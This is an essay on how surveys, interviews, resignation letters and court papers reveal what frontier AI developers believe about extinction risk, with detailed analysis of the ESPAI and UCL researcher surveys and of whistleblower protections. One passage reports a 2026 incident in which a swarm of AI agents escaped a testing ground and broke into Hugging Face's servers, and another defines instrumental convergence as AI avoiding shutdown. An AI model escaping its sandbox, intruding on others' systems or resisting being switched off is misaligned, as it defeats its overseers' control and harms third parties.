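# How to find out what AI developers believe about risk and why they build

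## What it means to know a developer's beliefs, and what stands in the way

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several of their founders and many of their staff have said that the technology could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, yet they continue to build it. Their beliefs about the danger and their reasons for building anyway matter to legislators who must decide how far to trust the companies, and to anyone who treats insiders' opinions as evidence about the risk. Researchers and journalists have tried to find out through surveys, interviews, forecasting contests and betting markets, and by reading resignation letters, spending decisions and court papers. These methods measure somewhat different things, and nearly all of them depend on people who have reasons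 to slant what they say.

### Marketing or sincerity

In September 2026 the question of what AI developers believe about risk reached a wider public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, publicly backed a warning that Jacob Coxon issued when he resigned from the company. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, the post came weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many readers took it for either a communications blunder or calculated fear marketing.

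Some critics who call the warnings marketing mean that the companies intend them that way. The technology critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that tales of rogue AI and civilisational disaster win press coverage and impress investors, and that the companies want the public to believe them for the money. Others make a claim only about effects. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour does not doubt that Hubinger speaks in good faith. He argues that a machine able to end humanity is also a machine worth an enormous share of society's resources, so the warning makes the technology seem more valuable whatever the speaker intends. The warning also gives developers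 a reason to keep building, since worse people will build the machine if conscientious people don't. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, draws on the study of media to reach much the same view, that the doom talk is part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

The claim about effects is harder to answer. No survey of staff could refute it, because it is consistent with anything such a survey might show. Testing it would mean studying investors and customers. Evidence about beliefs bears only on the claim about intentions.

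Those who think developers are sincere have two arguments against that claim. First, Sam Altman wrote on a personal blog in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed and with no product to advertise, that superhuman machine intelligence "is probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Second, if talk of extinction were good for business, the companies that profit most from AI spending should encourage it, but their leaders have mostly dismissed it. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven in a 2023 *New Yorker* profile, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear overhyped in 2018. Neither argument is conclusive. Jacobin points out that fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind, so expressing it was already useful in 2015. Nvidia, meanwhile, has no need to present itself as the careful builder among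 reckless ones. Still, a purely cynical campaign would have had to begin before there was much to sell, so cynicism is unlikely to explain all the talk of risk, though it may well explain some statements by some people.

### Credence, stated belief, motive and policy

Much of the disagreement comes from using "believe" for several things at once. A *credence* is the probability a person privately gives to a claim. A *stated belief* is what the person says, to whatever audience. Hubinger's "over 10%" is a stated belief; the credence behind it might be 12% or 50%, or there might be no settled number. Statements without numbers can reveal even less. Anyone whose credence in extinction is above zero can truthfully say that AI "could" kill everyone, so the most widely quoted sentence of the September dispute is compatible with almost any degree of worry.

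A *motive* is what someone wants from building AI, such as money, status, scientific interest, public benefit, or influence over the outcome. Even a perfect measurement of someone's credences would not reveal their motives. Two engineers might both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, but one stays in the job because he expects his shares to pay out long before anything goes wrong, while the other stays because she believes that having a careful person in her role lowers the risk to 9.9%.

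Finally, a company's *policy* is a product of boards, lawyers, deadlines and competitors, not a belief. OpenAI once declared that "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential", which commits the company to a way of acting but doesn't show what anyone there thinks. Policy can also run against the views of the staff closest to a problem. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and the executives had replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by twenty members of Congress, citing *The New York Times*, and is summarised in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a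 slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Anyone who inferred the staff's beliefs from OpenAI's conduct that spring would have been wrong about at least those two employees.

Whether a developer is sincere is a separate question from whether the developer is right. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030 but credits Coxon with showing what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking, because Coxon worked at the two companies for about three years. Someone with that experience can reliably report colleagues' opinions but may be poor at predicting whether humanity will survive. Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that press coverage mostly ignored this distinction and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. To judge sincerity, one can compare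 what a person says in different settings and look at what they give up to act on their beliefs. Judging accuracy requires examining their arguments about AI and their record of past predictions, both of which may be poor even if the person is sincere.

### Whose beliefs

The phrases "AI experts" and "the people building AI" lump together at least three groups. The first is AI researchers in general, meaning people who publish in the field, many of whom work at universities or at firms that have never trained a frontier model. The second is the staff of frontier developers, from safety researchers to sales teams. The third is the executives, a few dozen people who speak for their companies, own large stakes in them and set policy. Opinions may differ between these groups and within them. People who choose to work on AI safety were presumably more worried than average before they joined, so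 the views of Hubinger's team are a poor guide to what other engineers at the same company believe.

The Axios article shows how easy it is to treat the groups as one. It asks why the world is racing toward a technology "its own builders believe could destroy us", and supports that phrase with figures from the following people.

| Speaker | Position | Figure | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
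| Evan Hubinger | Staff, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 | 10–20% | AI causing human extinction |
| Elon Musk | Executive, xAI | Up to 20% | "The risk", without further definition |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |

One of the four is an ordinary employee, two run companies, and one no longer works for a developer. Only Hubinger's figure has a time limit, and Amodei's covers outcomes well short of extinction. The same article quotes Paul Christiano, newly appointed to OpenAI's board, who expects a permanent loss of control if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment. His forecast is conditional, so it isn't directly comparable to the others. Four prominent people can't represent several thousand less prominent ones, and an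 average of their numbers would be meaningless, though none of this makes the individual figures wrong.

Sources can disagree even about a speaker's rank. Jacobin calls Hubinger a senior employee, which makes the statement look officially approved, while Ball suggests that Hubinger may be only a rank-and-file employee.

### Why answers depart from beliefs

Even when a researcher asks the right people a precise question, the answers can differ from their credences, for reasons that need different remedies.

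The most familiar obstacle is *sensitivity bias*, which is people's tendency to adjust an answer when the truthful one could embarrass or harm them. An engineer who thinks the latest model is unsafe may tick "somewhat safe" on a questionnaire that the employer might see. The bias can also lead people to overstate risk. On a safety team, where colleagues have made major life changes because of the danger, someone who puts the risk at only 0.5% may find that awkward to admit.

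*Loyalty and career interest* influence what staff say even when nobody is likely to trace the answer to them. Staff hold shares whose value depends on the company's reputation, they like their colleagues, and they will want references. Someone might describe a botched safety test gently to a journalist just because a friend ran it. Ball recalls that Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to be freer to talk about the dangers of AI, and he had far less to fear for his career than a researcher three years out of a doctorate.

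Another obstacle, for executives, is *strategic communication*. A chief executive has reason to stress how powerful the technology is when raising money, and how well the company controls it when testifying to legislators. Altman, who had written darkly about AI in 2015, said in a November 2023 interview, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." By then OpenAI had customers, large investors and the attention of regulators, so he may have been speaking strategically, or he may have changed his mind. Outsiders can't tell which, so a single public statement by an executive is weak evidence of what that person believes.

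*Self-deception* is the distortion that most methods cannot detect. A researcher who loves the work but would have to give it up on concluding that it was too dangerous will find it unusually convincing that someone less careful would take the job. The researcher will repeat this sincerely to friends, to pollsters and in private. Self-deception can also exaggerate the danger, since it is flattering to think one's job decides the fate of the world. Ball suspects something similar, writing that technology companies promoted the myth of their own special genius so successfully "that they now seem to believe this myth themselves". Anonymity does not correct for self-deception, and neither do private papers, because a journal such as the one kept by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, can show at most what the writer told himself.

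*Preference falsification* is the economist Timur Kuran's term for hiding one's real view in order to fit in. It resembles sensitivity bias, but it affects everyday conversation as well as surveys, and it compounds. Six people at lunch might all privately doubt that the next model is safe, but each hears the other five sound confident, hides the doubt, and leaves more certain of being alone. Kuran used the idea to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the people who took part. Once a few spoke up, others discovered how many people agreed with them. This makes the statements of September 2026 harder to interpret, because a sudden wave of alarm from insiders may mean that their credences rose or, equally, that the same credences became easier to voice.

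### Contracts, dismissals and the law

Some of the pressure on staff has been contractual. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, nearly $2 million was at stake, and OpenAI backed down only after press coverage. The silence of people who left OpenAI before the change is therefore almost no evidence of what they thought.

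Kokotajlo was among thirteen current and former employees who published an open letter on 4 June 2024. In it, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. Ordinary whistleblower law was no help, they wrote, because it covers illegal activity and many of the risks in question broke no law. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

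- to drop and stop enforcing agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, and not to retaliate through a person's vested equity;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation;
- to support open criticism by staff, with trade secrets protected;
- not to punish staff who publish risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

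The list of signatures is itself evidence. Seven of the thirteen signatories gave their names. Five of the thirteen still worked at a frontier developer, and only one of those, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, signed openly. The other four, all at OpenAI, stayed anonymous.

The conflict returned on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation of the break-in.

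Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied a week later in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny leaking to the press and say they do not believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond the mandates of their jobs. By their account, Korbak followed the company's policies as they then stood, while OpenAI was still writing the rules for an unprecedented investigation. They say Balesni was negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep AI models monitorable, with the knowledge of board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang, they say, had authorised access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked the IT department to end it, and, after accidentally opening a sensitive message, reported this within minutes. Balesni put the accusation more sharply on social media, saying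 that OpenAI fired the three for placing safety above its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI rejects this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Speaking to Forlini (2026) for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company alleged a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations but gave no specifics. Constantin later described reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety research group Redwood Research. The twenty members of Congress asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

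The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not shared its findings, and the researchers cannot rebut charges that nobody has put to them. But for studying beliefs, the true cause matters less than what the remaining staff think it was. The three warn in their letter that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is", and people who don't know what is allowed tend to be more cautious than they need to be. The three have an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a measurement of the effect. Still, if OpenAI staff report less concern in a later survey than in one from before October 2026, it would be unwise to conclude that they have become less concerned.

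The law gives staff some protection, but with large gaps. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and that federal rules for private companies protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, which most warnings about AI safety don't involve. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security, public health or public safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both were still proposals in August 2026.

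California has gone further with SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026. It bars companies from adopting or enforcing any policy or contract that prevents employees from disclosing activities that pose a catastrophic risk, if the employees have reasonable cause to believe the risk is real, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). That answers part of the 2024 letter. But the threshold for catastrophic risk is high, at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The law also protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises this definition as narrow, and it seems to leave out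 most of the engineers who train the models. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, although contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, as San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* notes. Staff outside the definition can fall back on the state's general whistleblower statute, but it mostly helps only those who report a breach of the law.

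According to Greenberg Traurig, an employee may disclose information to the state attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority inside the company and authorised investigators. The firm's list does not include journalists, outside safety organisations or researchers conducting surveys.

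## Surveys of published AI researchers

People who publish AI research are easier to survey than the staff of frontier developers. Their papers list their names and email addresses, many work at universities, and few have signed anything that stops them from giving an opinion about the future. Many of the numbers that journalists attribute to "AI experts" therefore come from surveys of published researchers. The longest-running is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round is the best documented. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes it, first as a preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) and then as a journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (October 2025). The organisers have also published the questions and anonymised answers.

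### From a list of authors to 2,778 answers

A survey of this kind starts with a rule for who counts as an AI researcher. In 2023 the rule was publication during the previous year at one of six venues: the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. A fixed rule stops the organisers from picking people whose opinions they already know, but this one excludes an engineer who helped to train a frontier model and published nothing, even though it includes a doctoral student listed fourth on one accepted paper. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell objected that the six venues leave out the conferences devoted to AI ethics, whose authors might worry about different things.

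The team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of these addresses, 1,607 failed, which left 18,459 people who could have received the invitation. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, since mentioning extinction would mostly attract people who already think about it. But the emails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have guessed that the survey would ask about risk.

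Payment serves the same purpose as the vague invitation, because someone who finds talk of AI catastrophe silly may still answer a questionnaire that takes about 16 minutes if offered $50. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) tested this by offering $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen people and nothing to another 1,003. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. By the time the survey closed on 24 October 2023, after at least four reminders, 2,778 people, or 15% of those with working addresses, had answered at least one question.

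When writing new questions, the organisers asked researchers and students to talk through how they understood each draft. They then randomly assigned respondents different versions of many questions. This keeps the questionnaire short, because nobody has to answer everything. It also makes the survey an experiment on wording, because if two random halves of the same group give clearly different answers, the difference must come from the wording.

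### What respondents said about catastrophe

Each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all also answered a broader question, for which they assumed that machines will one day outperform humans at every task and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

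| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
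| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, given machines that outperform humans | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. "AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction" and "AI researchers see a 16% chance of extinction" therefore summarise the same answers, one using the median and the other the mean. Both statements are loose because neither figure is for extinction alone. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the organisers say they don't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some evidence, including write-in comments, suggests the fraction is low.

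Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. When asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful for humanity, 35% preferred a slower pace and 38% a faster one. Yet 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Someone who expects AI to turn out well, wants it sooner and sees a 5% chance of disaster would not be unusual in this sample.

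The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2022, although the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. The FAQ still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon" after the journal article had appeared. AI Impacts also has a post headed *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The number of respondents doesn't match any earlier round, so the post probably reports the 2024 survey, and if so the expected dates have moved closer again. But the latest round in AI Impacts' own list of surveys is still October 2023, and opinion may have shifted a lot since then.

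### How wording changes the answers

The largest wording effect in ESPAI is on forecast dates. The organisers asked some respondents when machines working without human help would be able to do every task better than people and at lower cost, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

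An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations is therefore hard to defend as a considered opinion. Gaps of more than sixty years also appeared in 2016 and 2022, so one unusual sample does not explain it. Grace and colleagues offer several possible causes. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and name one of the last jobs that would be, which may have made them think of obstacles. Some may not have thought of physical work until they read "occupations", or may have ignored the instruction about feasibility. The organisers do not know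 which of these matters most.

A second experiment varied only whether the question fixed the probabilities or the years. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance that machines would outperform humans to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. The organisers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three answers, then averaged the curves. The 50% point was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years. The published date of 2047 gives both versions equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. A different weighting of the same answers would have moved that date by years.

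Answers to the questions about catastrophe were more consistent, but not fully consistent. Respondents who were asked about extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI gave higher probabilities (median 10%, mean 19.4%) than those who were asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general (median 5%, mean 16.2%). The general question includes loss of control, so its probability can't be lower. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce such a gap in the means, and the medians differed in the same way in 2022. Mentioning a specific mechanism probably made the disaster easier to picture. Limiting the general question to the next hundred years lowered the mean by less than two points and didn't change the median.

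The question format also affected the answers. The mean for an "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, lower than every mean for extinction or disempowerment, even though "extremely bad" is at least as broad a category and respondents were told to assume that very capable machines would exist. One likely explanation is that people assign less probability to the last outcome when they must divide 100% among five.

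Effects of this size suggest that many respondents had no settled estimate before they read the question and based their answers on its wording. The safest findings are those that hold when the wording changes. The dates don't hold, but the median respondent gave catastrophe a chance of around 5% or 10% in all four versions.

### Whether "5%" means 5%

All four versions still require a percentage, and people who rarely think in probabilities may write "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". If the probability they have in mind is really one in a million, the headline result is an artefact of the answer format.

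Some evidence supports this worry. In a 2023 study, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction. When the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", the estimates dropped by nearly six orders of magnitude. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

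AI Impacts gives several reasons for doubting that its own respondents were so far off. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1, not 5. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, and if people who answer 5% mean almost zero, it is unclear what people who answer 10% or 50% mean. The effect has also been found only once, in people with less quantitative training than AI researchers. And if further reflection led people to tiny numbers, respondents who had already thought a lot about very capable machines should have given lower answers, but their median on the extinction questions was 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little.

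The argument from the distribution is the strongest of these. The argument from reflection is weaker, because people who already think a danger is large are more likely to spend time thinking about it. The journal article's data on this point also need care, because two tables in its appendix contradict each other. One shows 71% of the more thoughtful group giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, while the other puts the same group's median at 5%.

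A direct test would give a random half of AI researchers the lightning example and the "1 in X" format. ESPAI has not included one. Until someone runs it, "5%" is best read as a rough figure for a small chance that the respondent takes seriously.

### The people who did not answer

Eighty-five per cent of eligible researchers did not take part. If their opinions differ from those of the participants, the results will contain an error called non-response bias. Its largest possible size is easy to calculate.

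Take the finding that 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least 10%. Let q be the share of non-respondents who would have done the same. The share among everyone invited is then

0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × q.

The answers contain no information about q, the share among people who did not respond. The share in the whole population is about 6% if q is zero and about 91% if q is 100%. This interval is 85 percentage points wide because 85% of the people invited did not respond. Inviting two million authors would not narrow it if the response rate were still 15%.

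The formula can also be used in reverse to find how different non-respondents would have to be for a conclusion to fail. For the true share to be as low as 10%, only about 5% of non-respondents could hold a view that 38% of respondents hold, which would be an extraordinary difference between two groups of authors from the same conferences. The claim about the median is less secure. Some 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If only 48% of non-respondents would do the same, the share among all invited authors would be less than half, and the population median would fall below 5%, perhaps to 3% or 4%. The survey therefore supports the claim that a sizeable minority of these researchers see a substantial risk better than it supports the exact median reported in headlines.

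Further evidence makes the extreme values of q unlikely. Of the 3,270 people who opened the questionnaire, 492 left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before having to answer a question, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all 492 would have put the risk at zero, counting them would lower the 38% only to about 32%. Of the people who answered something, 95% reached the end. If questions about extinction drove sceptics away, more people should have quit partway through.

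Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women only 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the base rate, and people in Asia at 84%. Correcting for these gaps would change the risk figures only slightly. Women gave less extreme answers in both directions, but they made up only around a tenth of each sample. Respondents whose first degree was from Asia were more worried than the rest, with a median of 10% on the extinction questions, so a balanced sample might have produced slightly higher figures. The comparison cannot show whether more worried researchers were more likely to reply than otherwise similar colleagues.

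AI Impacts puts most weight on the respondents who had thought little about the subject. Those who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole group. They are unlikely to have joined the survey because they were worried about AI risk, so people who joined for that reason can't be producing the median. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the subject "a great deal" of thought, which also limits how many strongly worried people the sample could include.

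That argument is a good answer to the charge that alarmists flooded the survey. But it relies on the people whose "5%" is most doubtful, because they are the most likely to have made up a number on the spot. It also does less to rule out the opposite selection, where people who dislike this kind of forecasting ignore the invitation. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents in 2024 why they had declined, only twelve people replied. Two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, but twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to settle the matter.

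Another team's survey provides a limited check on ESPAI's results. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS about the same five outcomes. Of 2,652 people contacted, 524 (20%) responded, a somewhat higher rate than ESPAI's. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, somewhat below ESPAI's 5% but far above one in a million.

The best remedy would be to choose a few hundred non-respondents at random, pay them far more, follow up until most have answered, and compare their answers with those of the original respondents. AI Impacts says it could still offer some respondents higher payments. Money alone may not be enough, since the organisers offered $100 in an earlier round and the response rate, if anything, fell.

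### What researchers say when nobody suggests an answer

A University College London survey seems to contradict all this. In summer 2024, the team emailed researchers who had published AI papers and asked, among many other questions, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) conclude that researchers see AI as a much more "normal" technology than the public debate suggests. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting of the answers, was blunter in her headline, "Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not."

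*Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) was the first report on a survey that drew its list from four AI categories of arXiv, a preprint server popular with researchers in companies as well as universities. The survey team invited 99,516 people, paid none of them, and analysed 4,260 responses, about 50% more than ESPAI. The report called it the largest survey of AI researchers to date.

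The London survey's response rate depends on what one counts. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, the share of those invited who started the questionnaire (7,595 people). AI Impacts gives 4%, the share whose responses the team analysed. The fairest comparison with ESPAI counts people who opened each questionnaire, which gives 7.6% for the London survey and about 18% for ESPAI. If only analysed responses count, the worst-case interval for any result of the London survey is about 96 points wide. Having more respondents did not make the survey more representative. The team published no comparison with non-respondents, though it acknowledges that people who chose to answer are unlikely to be perfectly typical.

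The results would be compatible even if both samples were perfect, because ESPAI respondents gave a probability and the London respondents named a priority. A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI ends in human extinction and be certain that it is already spreading misinformation online. She would put the chance of extinction at 5%, but might well name misinformation when asked what worries her most. She would then appear in one report as evidence of widespread concern about extinction and in the other as evidence against it.

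ESPAI and the London survey agree fairly well about which risks researchers put first. In ESPAI, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information such as deepfakes came first, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly came seventh when the scenarios were ranked by extreme concern. The London respondents most often named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

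The 3.4% figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They read 3,718 answers by hand and assigned each to up to three of 51 categories. Existential risk is counted separately from "alignment and control" (4.0%), "disempowerment" (1.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and an unspecific "safety" category (1.6%), illustrated by an answer that "AGI is approaching but we are not ready". Together, these five categories come to at most 12%, which would make the combined category larger than malicious use. But combining the various kinds of misuse would bring that total to nearly 25%, so the ranking of worries depends partly on how finely the answers are divided.

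Still, the open question shows what researchers already had in mind, whereas ESPAI prompts them to think about extinction by asking for its probability. If half of all AI researchers felt a 5% chance of human extinction as most people would feel a 5% chance of a plane crash, more than a few per cent would probably have mentioned it. That so few did suggests that many hold the figure without much conviction, or regard the danger as too distant to occupy them. The open question may be better for predicting what researchers will do, but it doesn't measure the probability they give to catastrophe.

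### The charge of bias

Both surveys come from people with views on the subject. O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation focused on existential risk runs ESPAI, and that asking for the probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which have a long-standing interest in AI catastrophe, paid for the 2023 round. In Scientific American, Mitchell raised doubts about the kind of person who responds to such an invitation.

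AI Impacts replies that money for this work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone. It adds that much of the money it raised went to respondents to reduce non-response bias, and that spending around $100,000 on this would be strange if it meant to bias the results. It also cites a 2022 trial in response to the suspicion that its name attracts people who are worried about AI. It sent invitations with various combinations of logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about extinction. Response rates were all about the same, at 8% to 9% before further reminders, though the organisers admit that this was not a careful experiment.

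The reply convincingly answers the suspicion that somebody manipulated the results. The organisers registered their analysis in advance, and outsiders can check it. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* presents Tom Adamczewski's new analysis of the data, with code that anyone can run. The reply is less convincing about the choice of questions. People who care about extinction ask about extinction, and what they ask about becomes the headline, even if nobody is dishonest. O'Donovan and colleagues call existential risks "speculative" and argue that policymakers should concentrate on harms already of public concern. Their question likewise produced a finding that fit their view, without any dishonesty.

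### Other populations, and the missing one

The results of these surveys vary more with the choice of experts than with anything else. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed people who were about to attend, most of them leaders or prominent thinkers in AI safety. The 59 who agreed to have their answers published gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median is five times ESPAI's usual median, as one might expect from people who chose to work on the danger.

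In the oldest well-known survey, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, including participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence and the hundred most-cited AI authors. The groups' combined answers gave about a one in three chance that machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, though ESPAI adopted its scale of outcomes. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, 36% of 327 respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That survey reached about 5% of its target population.

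*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked mainly at the reasons behind researchers' views. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Those least concerned about catastrophe also tended to know least about such arguments. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may seek them out, and a single survey of 111 people can't show which. It does show that expertise in machine learning does not guarantee familiarity with the debate about its risks.

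None of these surveys separates out the people who work at frontier developers. The closest comparison is between industry and academia, and it shows little difference. In ESPAI, both groups gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions and 5% for an extremely bad outcome. The median for an extremely good outcome was slightly higher in industry, at 12.75% against 10% in academia. In the London survey, Karanam reports, about the same small share of each group named existential risk. Respondents from industry were more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and more of them thought that the public worries too much about AI.

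"Industry" in these comparisons means any company, from a frontier developer to a bank with a machine learning team. ESPAI under-represents industry, and an author list misses everyone at a frontier developer who does not publish, including most executives and sales staff and many engineers. Some frontier researchers took part in ESPAI, and the respondents who agreed to be thanked by name include Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Tomasz Korbak, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed. But their answers are among 2,778 anonymous ones. The published medians might be the same even if every frontier employee in the sample had answered 50%, or 0%, so learning what frontier staff believe requires surveys inside the companies or other methods.

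## Anonymous surveys of staff at frontier developers

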